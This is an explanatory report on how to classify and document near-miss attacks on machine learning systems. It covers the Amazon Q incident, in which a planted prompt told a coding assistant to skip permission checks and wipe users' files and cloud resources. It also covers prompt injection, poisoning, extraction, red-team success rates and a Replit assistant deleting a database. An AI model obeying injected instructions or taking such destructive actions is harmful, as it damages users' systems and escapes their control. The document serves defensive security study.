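# Documenting almost-successful attacks on machine learning systems

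## What counts as an almost-successful attack?

An almost-successful attack on a machine learning system, or near miss, is a real attack that gets past at least one defence but fails to achieve its goal. A machine learning system here means a trained model together with the data, software, tools and people its owners rely on to build and use it. An attack is a deliberate attempt to steal, alter, disable or misuse such a system.

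The term "near miss" comes from accident prevention, where it means an event that hurt nobody but easily could have, given a slight change in timing or position. Airlines and hospitals collect reports of such events because they expose a weakness before anyone is hurt. Security teams have the same reason to document almost-successful attacks, and a second reason is that an attacker, unlike bad weather, can study what stopped the attempt and come back with a better one.

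### Systems and the attacks on them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts four things as parts of a system: the model, its data, the steps by which developers train, test and release it, and the software around it. That software has become more important because developers now give models access to private data and tools for taking actions.

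Four kinds of attack recur. In poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something its builders didn't intend; the technique goes back at least to attacks on spam filters in 2008. In evasion, the attacker slightly alters an input to a trained model so that the model misreads it. The standard example is a stop sign that a vision model takes for a speed limit sign. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses the answers to work out its design or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act for the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types the instructions.

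Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who plants instructions in outside data can steer an agent without directly controlling it.

Modern cryptography often relies on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. A filter therefore normally catches most malicious inputs but lets some through, and attacks that partly succeed should be expected.

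Documented real attacks are nonetheless scarce. Drawing on studies from 2023 and 2024, Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to elaborate attacks on the model itself, because the older methods are cheaper and more reliable. An attack on a machine learning system may therefore well begin in ordinary software and reach the model late or not at all.

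### From hypothesis to breach

An invented example helps to distinguish near misses from similar cases. A company uses a language model as a mail assistant that reads incoming mail and can send replies. It has three defences: a filter on incoming mail, the model's training to ignore instructions that strangers put in messages, and a rule that blocks attachments to unknown addresses.

A hypothesis is a claimed weakness that nobody has yet demonstrated on a realistic system. For example, an engineer notices that the assistant both reads mail from strangers and sends mail, and she reasons that a stranger could get it to forward the customer list. Her evidence is an argument, and even a very good argument can't show how the three defences behave when someone actually tries the attack.

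A demonstration is an attack that testers or researchers carry out to show that it works. Here the company's red team (people or automated tools that attack a system on its owner's behalf to test it) writes the email, and the customer list arrives in a test mailbox. Placing an event on this rung requires a record of the email, the model version, the settings, and which defences were running, so that somebody else can repeat the attack. The defences are easy to leave out of the record, but they change what the result means, because a success with the incoming filter off shows little about the system with the filter on.

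Now a real attacker sends a similar email, and the incoming filter deletes it. This is a blocked attempt, a real attack stopped by the first defence it met. The company needs evidence that the sender was a real attacker, not one of its own testers, and logs showing that the filter caught the message and that nothing happened deeper in the system.

Suppose instead that the email passes the filter. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and drafts a message with the customer list attached, but the sending rule rejects the address. This is the near miss, and documenting it requires evidence that the attack got past a defence and that the list never left. Teams usually find the first easier to establish. A log entry can show that the email passed the filter, but showing that nothing leaked means checking every route the list could have taken.

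In a breach, a real attack reaches its goal, and the list arrives in the attacker's mailbox. The effect itself is the evidence, whether the company finds the outgoing message in its logs or a stranger finds the list for sale.

The lower two rungs, hypotheses and demonstrations, concern what could happen, while the upper three concern what a real attacker did. A higher rung does not mean greater danger, since a demonstration that defeats all three defences is more alarming than a hundred emails that the filter stops. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, similarly grades the evidence behind each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack could use. It is not a rung, because it can sit in a system for years without any attack. Pustozerova and colleagues list several catalogued vulnerabilities in AI agents, including EchoLeak.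 A catalogue number identifies the flaw but does not show whether anyone has exploited it.

The phrase "at least one defence" is also somewhat ambiguous. If the company counts its login page as a defence, every attack by a registered user has already got past one, so more attacks count as near misses. If it counts only the sending rule, the same events are blocked attempts. The events themselves don't determine which defences to count, so the company has to list them beforehand and keep to that list for its counts to be comparable from year to year.

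### Definitions that disagree

Standards bodies, legislators and researchers have drawn these lines in different places. Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, safety work aims to protect outsiders from the AI system, while security work aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Safety definitions tend to depend on harm to people and property, and security definitions on the state of data and services.

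Among security terms, "attack" has the plainest definition, and it covers failed attempts. Pustozerova and colleagues take theirs from ISO/IEC 27000:2018, an international standard under which an attack is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization. In July 2026 a new edition replaced that standard, and the foreword of the new edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), describes it as "no longer a terminology document". A similar definition survives in ISO/IEC 27002, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). It defines an attack as a "successful or unsuccessful unauthorized attempt".

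ISO/IEC 27002 also defines a sequence, from event to incident to breach. A security event is an occurrence that indicates a possible breach or a failure of controls. One or more related events become an incident if they can harm the organisation's assets or compromise its operations. Near misses therefore count as incidents, because the harm only has to be possible. A breach requires an actual compromise that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of protected information, or to unwanted access to it.

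The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022, which sets cybersecurity duties for operators in important sectors, instead treats incidents and near misses as mutually exclusive. Article 6 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and a near miss as an event that could have done so but that was "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". This definition is much broader than the rung of the same name, since it requires neither an attacker nor a failed defence. A malicious email that the first filter deletes would qualify, as would a technician's mistake that happened to do no damage.

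The interpretation of that definition is disputed. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) treats near misses under NIS2 as false positives, meaning alarms that do not correspond to actual incidents. This seems wrong, or at least unhelpful. A false alarm normally means that nothing dangerous was happening, whereas an assistant that has attached the customer list to a message for a stranger is a real danger, even if a rule happened to catch it. The paper also quotes only the first half of the definition, leaving out events that "did not materialise" even if nobody prevented them. But it is right that EU law gives organisations no rule for telling false positives from true ones. It also quotes an older NIST definition of an incident, from 2012, that includes an "imminent threat of violation" of security policy, so a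 near miss could well be an incident under the American definition.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI incidents by the harm they cause. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an AI hazard, a category that expressly includes near misses. It also includes AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. The category is therefore broad enough to include a well-founded hypothesis,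 a red team's demonstration and a real attack that stopped one step short.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw finer distinctions. A hazard is a condition of the system, and it becomes a situation once the system meets an outside environment. An incident is an event, either a harm event, which caused harm, or a near miss, which could have but did not. Wei and Heim therefore classify a near miss as an incident, whereas the OECD classifies it as a hazard. They don't present their definition as ideal or ready for use, and they exclude security incidents in which outside attackers compromise a system. Applying the definition to attacks goes beyond its original scope, but it is a fairly natural extension. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the same work when they describe near misses as a valuable source of learning.

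The near miss at the mail company shows how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | Label for the event | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27002, Bureau of Indian Standards | Attack and incident, but no breach | The event could have harmed the company's assets |
| NIS2, European Union | Near miss, and so no incident | The customer list stayed confidential |
| OECD, Perset and Aranda | Hazard | No harm followed |
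| Wei and Heim, stretched to cover attacks | Incident, of the near-miss type | Harm could have followed |

A table of the year's "AI incidents" would include this email under only two of the four definitions. Anyone comparing totals from different sources therefore needs to check which definition each source uses.

A different approach defines an incident by what the developer has promised. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk of, say, a large cyberattack. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in that argument. A customer list would fall outside the proposal's scope, but the same test could apply to it. If a company has claimed that its model ignores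 instructions from strangers, one email that the model obeys refutes the claim, whatever the sending rule did afterwards. Under this definition nobody has to guess how close the harm was, but a developer who claims little will have few incidents.

### Hard cases

The classification in the NIS2 row of the table is open to dispute. The list stayed confidential, but the assistant briefly acted on a stranger's behalf, which arguably compromised the integrity of the service. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to violate the availability of the system, the integrity of its behaviour or the privacy of its data. For predictive models, they define an integrity violation as making the system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's. If that definition is extended to the mail assistant, the attack had already violated integrity before the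 sending rule came into play, and was a near miss only for privacy.

Whether an attack succeeded therefore depends on which goal is meant. The same problem arises when an attack passes through several organisations' systems on the way to its target. In the 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the tool's code repository, but the instructions failed to run on customers' machines. This was a successful breach of the repository and a near miss for the customers. A record that gives only one of these outcomes will mislead some readers, which can be avoided by listing each goal with its own outcome.

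Timing also complicates the classification, because a team may discover an attack before it is finished. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples and later shows the model an input with the same pattern to trigger a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Suppose a team finds the poisoned examples after training but before anyone has used the trigger. The attacker has breached the training data but has not yet caused a wrong answer. Whether to call this a near miss depends on whether the team has removed the backdoor, because until then the attack could still succeed.

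Chance is another difficulty. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same malicious email may work on one try and fail on the next. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.2, a single email fails four times out of five, and the company, seeing one failure, may credit the model's training. But ten such emails have about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. The company can estimate *p* by replaying the email many times against the same version of the model. If 100 replays all fail, *p* is probably below about 3 per cent. If 20 succeed, the original failure was due to chance. Either way, the email got past the incoming filter and fell short of its goal, so it stays on the near-miss rung. The replays affect only how much trust the model's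 training deserves.

Some attackers intend to fail. They may plant a harmless payload as a protest, or to embarrass a company into fixing a flaw. Others are testing the system's defenses. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that require only the ability to send queries and read the responses, and even a rejected query gives such an attacker information. A run of failures in the logs may be the first stage of a model extraction, or practice for an evasion. If the goal was to learn what the filter lets through, the attacker achieved it, and the blocked attempts together amount to a breach. Since defenders rarely know what an attacker wanted, it is safer to classify an event by what the payload would have done had every step worked, and to note any stated motive separately, because attackers have obvious reasons to claim afterwards that they never intended any harm.

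Sometimes the defender cannot tell whether an attack worked. Data theft leaves the original data in place. The queries used to extract a model can look like ordinary use, and the copied model may never appear in public. Slow attacks are even harder to assess. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise built up in small steps. They add that incidents happen between people and agents, so there may be no single agreed account of what took place.

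An organisation should record an attack as a near miss only if it has positive evidence that the attack fell short, such as a log of the rejected message or a complete record of outgoing traffic. Seeing no damage is weak evidence of this if nobody was in a position to see it. Without positive evidence, the organisation should record the outcome as unknown.

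## Which real attacks on machine learning systems have nearly succeeded?

The best-documented near miss is the July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, in which Amazon sent customers software containing an instruction to wipe their computers. Almost everything happened on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, so outsiders could check much of the story against public logs. Google has reported several other possible near misses, but outsiders can check much less about those.

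### How the attacker got into Amazon Q

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes a coding assistant called Amazon Q Developer, which programmers can use through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's code is public on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, but only accounts with write access can commit changes to the code.

AWS uses its CodeBuild service to test proposed code changes automatically. Testing a change means running it, so a stranger's code could run on a CodeBuild machine before anyone at AWS had read it. The machine's memory held a token, in effect a password to the code repository. In a bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS (2025) explains that code in a pull request could copy the memory and extract the token, and that an attacker had done this. Anyone could already read the public code, but the token also allowed its holder to change it.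 AWS acknowledges in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the token was "inappropriately scoped".

The attacker also took a token for a second AWS repository, a programming library called the SDK for .NET. AWS told SC Media that users of that library didn't need to do anything (*Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt*, 2025).

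According to AWS, the attacker used the stolen token to commit the change. If so, nobody approved it, and teaching reviewers to be more careful wouldn't have helped. This conflicts with a popular version of the story, in which a careless reviewer approved a stranger's pull request. In *Amazon's AI assistant almost nuked a million developers' production environments*, the security firm Koi asked how the change could have made it through AWS's entire review process, and raised the possibility of a hijacked reviewer's account, an insider, or reviewers with too many pull requests to check.

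The date of the theft is less clear. The attacker told the news site 404 Media about a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access". Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, searched for it in GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. In Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, he reports no activity in the repository that month from lkmanka58, the account that later planted the code. In a follow-up on his blog, mbgsec (2025), he adds that he found no deleted pull requests from June either, though on 13 June the account had created its own repository to experiment with AWS credentials.

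This doesn't refute the attacker's story, because the attacker could have used a different account. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* also describes a way to hide such a theft, in which the attacker opens a harmless pull request, adds the malicious code, waits for the automatic build to run, then overwrites the history. AWS has confirmed the theft, but the June date comes only from the attacker.

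### From the commit to the fix

Bargury's timeline uses the times that GitHub recorded, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | lkmanka58 posts a complaint calling Amazon Q deceptive and useless |
| 13 July, 19:26 | Another account, atonaamz, adds a backup file with nothing visibly wrong in it |
| 13 July, 19:41 | An AWS automation account creates a tag, a label for one version of the code, named "stability" |
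| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the wiping instruction into the backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the packaging script so that it fetches the backup file |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS reverses the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes the story |

The attacker put the instruction in the backup file under the "stability" tag, away from the main code, and made only a small addition to the main code's packaging script, the program that assembles the extension for release. That addition downloaded the backup file and replaced one of the extension's source files with it, but only when AWS was building the Amazon Q extension for the public. It did nothing in test builds, so testing them would not have revealed the attack.

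The addition also copied its commit message from a real change by atonaamz. Bargury could not determine whether atonaamz was an innocent developer whose work served as cover. He also could not determine who triggered the automation that created the tag. He told The Stack that the attacker was sophisticated, citing the split, the copied message and the choice of a Sunday.

Once in place, the code was meant to start the Q command-line tool, a version of the assistant that runs in a terminal window. It let the assistant use all its tools without permission and prevented it from asking the user anything. It then passed along the instruction, which Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* printed in full. The assistant was to return the computer to a "near-factory state" by deleting the user's files, starting with the home directory,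 and to keep a log of what it deleted. It was also to find the user's AWS login profiles and use them to delete cloud resources by shutting down servers, emptying storage and deleting user accounts.

The instruction here would have come from the product itself, so no stranger's message had to get past the model, unlike in the invented mail example.

Published sources give different dates for the fix and for the AWS bulletin announcing it. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that AWS noticed suspicious activity on 23 July and released a clean version on 24 July. That can't be right, because the clean version, 1.85.0, had been out since 19 July. TechRadar may have mistaken the announcement for the fix, since AWS first published its bulletin at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, which was already 24 July in UTC. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection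 on Amazon Q* (2025) dates the bulletin to 19 July, but AWS's page gives 23 July.

Koi says that version 1.84 contained the instruction "for five whole days". About five days passed between the malicious commit and its removal, but for the first four the code was in the repository and had not reached any customer. Version 1.84.0 was the newest release for about 31.5 hours. It stayed longer on the machines of people who had installed it and didn't update, which is why AWS asked customers to remove it.

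How AWS found the attack is also disputed. AWS says that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering reported the CodeBuild weakness, and that its own staff then discovered somebody had already used it. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, claimed that Amazon acted because a reporter asked questions. The GitHub timestamps support AWS's account, because they show that it removed the code more than four days before the article appeared. Tom's Hardware also noticed that AWS had changed its rules for outside contributions on 18 July. Quinn could still be right if the reporter called several days before publishing.

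On either version, none of AWS's routine checks stopped the release. Somebody outside the company prompted the search.

### Did the code run?

AWS's public description of the incident grew more serious over three days. Its first bulletin, as quoted by SC Media, described a code modification that "was attempted". iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that AWS said at that stage that the code had not affected any end users. By 25 July, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to customers, but said the code "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error".

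Others said the faulty instruction did execute. The Stack reported that it could be seen executing on customers' machines, but did not name anyone who had seen this. The security firm Wiz made the same claim in *CodeBreach* and added that the attack failed because of a typo.

Amazon's own entry in the public catalogue of software flaws largely resolves this. According to the entry, as reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the injected code "executes when the extension is launched", but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the Q command-line tool. The planted code therefore ran but failed to start the assistant. AWS's statement that the code didn't execute is true only of the assistant, and AWS would have avoided a good deal of suspicion by saying so in its bulletin.

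AWSInsider attributed the attack's failure to the format of the prompt, which it said Amazon Q couldn't interpret. But if the call failed, the model presumably never received the prompt, so the attack gives no evidence on whether the model would have refused to wipe a computer. An engineer could find out by correcting the error and running the code on a disposable machine, but the result would be a demonstration, separate from the near miss.

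In a third account, the attacker says the failure was deliberate. The attacker, quoted in SC Media, called the code "a wiper designed to be defective" and said it was planted to see whether Amazon would admit its poor security. Kevin McLaughlin wrote in The Information that if this was a test, AWS had failed it.

Some evidence supports the attacker's version. Someone who took such care over the packaging script might well have checked one command, and The Stack thought the error was probably intentional. According to iTnews, the attacker also told 404 Media that the same access would have allowed real wiping commands or a program for stealing information. Either would have been simpler than asking an AI assistant to do the damage.

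The code can't show whether the syntax error was intentional, because an intentional error looks the same as an accidental one. Careful programmers often make typos, and this attacker had kept the code out of test builds, where a mistake might have shown up. The attacker's own account is weak evidence, and a protester could have shipped a harmless message instead of a nearly complete wiper.

Judged by its payload, this was an attempt to destroy customers' files and cloud resources, whatever the attacker intended.

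### Did anyone lose data?

AWS said no customer resources were affected. Quinn objected in Last Week in AWS that the company couldn't know that. The instruction told the assistant to log its deletions in a file on the user's computer, and AWS had no way to inspect that file on every machine running version 1.84.0.

The objection was a good one against AWS's first statement, which gave no reason for confidence, but it is much weaker against the later explanation. Every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same code, so if the error always blocks the call, it did so on every machine, and AWS didn't need to inspect any of them. AWS also published a digital fingerprint of the release, so anyone with an old copy can confirm that it's the right one and test it. If the payload had run, someone would probably have noticed, because people tend to notice when their home directory is deleted, though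 they might never notice a stolen password.

That reasoning only covers the wiping instruction. The token gave the attacker write access to several AWS tools, and Bargury asked in The Stack whether there had been other exploitations that AWS had fixed silently or never found. He also asked how long the repositories had been vulnerable, what the token permitted and what AWS had asked GitHub to delete. His investigation became harder as the attacker's account and repositories vanished from GitHub. According to mbgsec, he could still retrieve some of the code through GitHub's permanent commit identifiers, but not the attacker's June repository, which he had happened to read the day before it disappeared.

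Bargury, Koi and Wiz all sell protection against this kind of attack, so they gain from making it look alarming, while AWS gains from making it look minor. All four agree that the attacker had write access, that AWS shipped the code, and that nobody has identified a customer who lost anything because of it, so these points are fairly reliable.

This was a near miss for customers only because the attacker's own code contained a mistake. AWS's access controls, code review and release checks had all failed or been bypassed by the time version 1.84.0 reached a customer. A company that recorded only the outcome might wrongly conclude that its defences had worked.

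### Researchers repeat the theft

A month later Wiz showed that much the same attack was possible against an even more important AWS repository. AWS had protected some of its CodeBuild projects with a filter that let only pull requests from approved GitHub accounts trigger a build. The filter identified accounts by the number GitHub gives each one, but it checked only whether an account's number contained an approved number, not whether the two were equal.

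GitHub numbers new accounts in order, and Wiz estimated that about 200,000 are created a day. At that rate, a new number containing any given six-digit number comes up about every five days. The researchers prepared 200 registrations, waited until the counter was about 100 short of a number they wanted, and submitted them all at once, and one of the new accounts got that number.

The researchers then opened a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained code for extracting the token. After the Amazon Q attack, AWS had added protection against copying a build machine's memory, but it had missed one process, and the researchers took the token from that process's memory. They used it to make themselves administrators of the repository for AWS's JavaScript library. Wiz estimates that 66 per cent of cloud environments contain that library. The AWS Console, the website where customers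 manage their accounts, also contains it.

The researchers stopped there, changed nothing in the product, and told AWS on 25 August 2025. AWS corrected the filter within two days, and the researchers published their method in January 2026. The event was a demonstration because of what they did after gaining access, but up to the moment they stopped, AWS's logs would have looked much the same for a real attack.

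AWS (2026) says that it then audited the logs of the affected public repositories and its own records of account activity, and found that no one else had used the weakness. A claim of "no breach" needs this kind of positive evidence, though outsiders have to trust AWS's account of the logs.

An event also needs an attacker to be on the ladder, even if it causes damage. In the same month as the Amazon Q attack, an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a company's database. Koi attributes the deletion to a bug. Without an attacker, it was neither a near miss nor a breach in the sense used here.

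### Cases reported by Google

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users, who can mark messages as spam or legitimate. In *Attacks Against Machine Learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described how spammers try to poison the filter's training data by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

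Google could observe the surges of reports directly. The claim that spammers coordinated them to change what the filter learned is an inference, but a pretty safe one, since few ordinary users want more spam. The effect on the filter is less clear. If Google discarded the reports before training on them, these were blocked attempts. If the filter learned from some of them but still caught the spam, they were near misses. If it let a batch of spam through for an afternoon, that was a small breach, because the spammers briefly got what they wanted. The word "attempts" suggests that Google considered them failures, but without a measurement of the spam that got through, the right entry is "outcome unknown".

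The second case is an attempt at model extraction. In February 2026 Google reported that somebody had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. This text is valuable because a competitor can train another model to imitate it. Google said its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

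Here too, Google observed the prompts and inferred their purpose from their content. If Google is right about the outcome, this was a near miss, because the prompts reached a working model and only a later defence withheld the reasoning the attacker wanted. But a model's ordinary answers are also useful for training, and the sender of 100,000 prompts may have collected many of them. Google wants customers to believe that its defences work, and it benefits commercially if the public regards copying a model through its answers as theft. These interests do not make the report false, but they are a reason to want to know how many prompts Gemini answered before the defence took effect.

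The third example is a count rather than a single case. In 2026 Google searched public web pages for prompt injections and counted the malicious ones. Such a search can show that someone has prepared an attack by putting text on a page, but not that any AI agent has read the text or obeyed it. Until a model reads the page, no defence has stopped the attack or let it through, so it can't yet be classed as a blocked attempt, a near miss or a breach.

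### Why counts of attempts say little

Attempt counts like these are not enough to measure danger, because they don't show how many attempts reached a working target or how many of those succeeded. A working target is a system that takes in the malicious material and has whatever tools and permissions the attack depends on. If *N* is the number of attempts, *r* the share that reach a working target, and *s* the share of those that succeed, the number of breaches is *N* × *r* × *s*.

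Suppose a search of the web finds 1,000 malicious pages one year and 2,000 the next. If agents with the relevant tools opened 100 of the pages in the first year and 50 in the second, the number of attacks that had any chance of working halved even though the number of pages doubled. The number of such attacks can also rise while the number of pages falls, if the pages are in places that agents visit constantly. A better search tool will also find more pages even if nobody has written new ones.

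It is also unclear what should count as one attempt. The Gemini campaign involved over 100,000 prompts, but it may have been one attacker running one script. Each of Bursztein's four attempts involved many separate reports. The attack on Amazon Q involved a stolen token and two malicious commits, but a list of attempts might show it as a single entry, alongside web pages that no agent ever opened.

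A count of total installations can overstate how many users an attack exposed. The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated summary in its AI incident monitor, describes nearly a million users as exposed. The figure resembles the 964,000 installations that SC Media took from the extension's download page, which counts every installation since AWS first offered it. The compromised version, 1.84.0, was the newest release for less than a day and a half, and Koi acknowledges that nobody outside AWS knows how many people installed it. The number of working targets would be smaller still, because the code needed the separate command-line tool, and the cloud part of the instruction needed a saved AWS login.

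From that number we could tell how much damage a working version could have done, but not how likely the attack was to succeed. Every copy of version 1.84.0 failed because of the same syntax error in one file, so the failures were not independent, as they would be in repeated tries of one malicious email against a model. A hundred thousand such failures are no more reassuring than one, because a single correction by the attacker would have removed this obstacle on every machine.

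Finally, defenders can only count the attempts they notice. The Gmail surges and Gemini prompts were conspicuous because of their volume. An attacker who sent a few hundred well-chosen prompts from many accounts might go unnoticed, and would probably have a better chance of success. AWS's checks missed the Amazon Q attack until after the release, so a count based on its alerts on 17 July might well have shown no attack.

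## How do security tests record attacks that succeed only in part?

Testers can count failed attempts, which defenders facing real attackers usually can't. They usually report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. This rate depends on the attacker's skill, the number of tries and the definition of success, as well as on the system. A partial success in such a test isn't a near miss, because no real attacker is involved.

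### What to settle before a test

Suppose the company from the invented mail example asks its red team to attack the assistant. Before starting, the team should write down its goal (getting the customer list out), what will count as success (the complete list in a test mailbox), what access the testers have, how many attempts they will make and how long they may spend. If the team defines success only afterwards, people will argue about whether a message containing half the list counts, and whoever wants to release the product will say the attack failed.

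The number of attempts needs to be fixed in advance because stopping at the first success inflates the average reported success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the testers stop as soon as one works, then report one success divided by the number of attempts. If the first attempt works, they report 100 per cent. For a true rate of *p*, the reported rate averages *p* ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*), which here is about 26 per cent, more than two and a half times the true rate.

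Hours deserve their own entry, because one attempt may take a script a second or an expert a week.

Access covers both the accounts and documents that testers can use and whether they can practise on the test itself. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how the company tested the model, shows how much practice matters. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with earlier Claude models as targets, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards against prompt injection.

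| Model | First Shade attacker | Stronger Shade attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 resisted the first attacker much better than Fable 5.1 did, but the second much worse. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the attacker and the system, and even the ranking of systems may change with the attacker. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers can't normally train on the exact situation they will face, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That seems right, so neither column estimates how often real attacks succeed.

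Testers also have to record which model and settings produced the results. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. The name "Fable 5.1" in the table is also slightly misleading, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a safety filter flags a request as related to hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 supplied 95 per cent of the valid responses, so the 9.26 per cent figure mostly measures Opus 4.8.

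Other people can reuse a success rate if the conditions behind it are recorded too. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a method for ranking the risks to a particular machine learning system, using a dataset of published success rates and the conditions behind each. The system's owner answers a questionnaire with one kind of attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. The method then retrieves results from similar attacks on similar systems, which it could not do with percentages alone.

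### Judging words or checking actions

The simplest way to decide whether an attack worked is to read the model's reply, but replies are poor evidence of what the model did. The mail assistant might say that it forwarded the customer list when the sending tool had returned an error, or it might send the list and then reply with an ordinary summary of the inbox.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test environment that checks an agent's actions, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. The agent works with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat, and the malicious instructions are placed where text from a stranger would normally appear, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a fixed program inspects the state of the simulated world after each run to see, for instance, whether an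 email was sent or money moved. AgentDojo also runs each of the attacker's goals as if the user had asked for it, to test whether the agent can do it at all. Without this check, an agent that was unable to make a bank transfer would appear to have resisted an attack requesting one.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, credit AgentDojo with testing the consequences of an attack as well as whether the model's text complies, though they note that its cases remain synthetic. *AgentDojo* describes its first attacks and defences as relatively simple. The benchmark's contents have probably changed since, because *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts more than 900 combinations of task and attack. Two AgentDojo scores may therefore come from different sets of cases, so a record should give the version.

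Testers would have to write a check for every goal, so they often use another model as the judge instead. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether attacks on its browser extension had worked. The judge missed almost no real successes but sometimes reported false ones, so Anthropic considered its estimate of robustness conservative.

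The estimate errs on the safe side, but false alarms badly distort low rates. If 10 attacks in 1,000 succeed and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990, the report will show about 20 successes. A new defence that stopped every real attack would appear only to halve the rate. For the browser test in its September 2026 card, Anthropic used a program to check the outcome.

Checking only the final state can miss partial successes. If the assistant attaches the customer list and the sending rule rejects the message, no email goes out, and the check returns the same result as if the assistant had ignored the attack. Only the trace, which lists the tools the assistant called and what it asked them to do, shows the difference. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models on AgentDojo, judged success from both the final state and the trace. Testers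 who keep the traces can look for partial successes later, even if they originally scored only pass or fail.

### Pass, fail and the stages between

Pass-or-fail scoring is easy to repeat and to turn into a rate, but it treats all failures alike. A graded score for the mail assistant might give 0 if the assistant ignores the hidden instructions, 1 if it opens the customer list, 2 if it drafts a message with the list attached, 3 if it tries to send the message, and 4 if the list arrives.

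These numbers rank the stages but don't measure the distances between them, so averaging them is risky. Suppose half the runs in a test of 100 end at stage 4 and half at stage 0, while in another test all 100 runs end at stage 2. Both tests average 2, but the first system lost the list 50 times and the second never lost it. Reporting how many runs ended at each stage shows this difference and is no harder than reporting the average.

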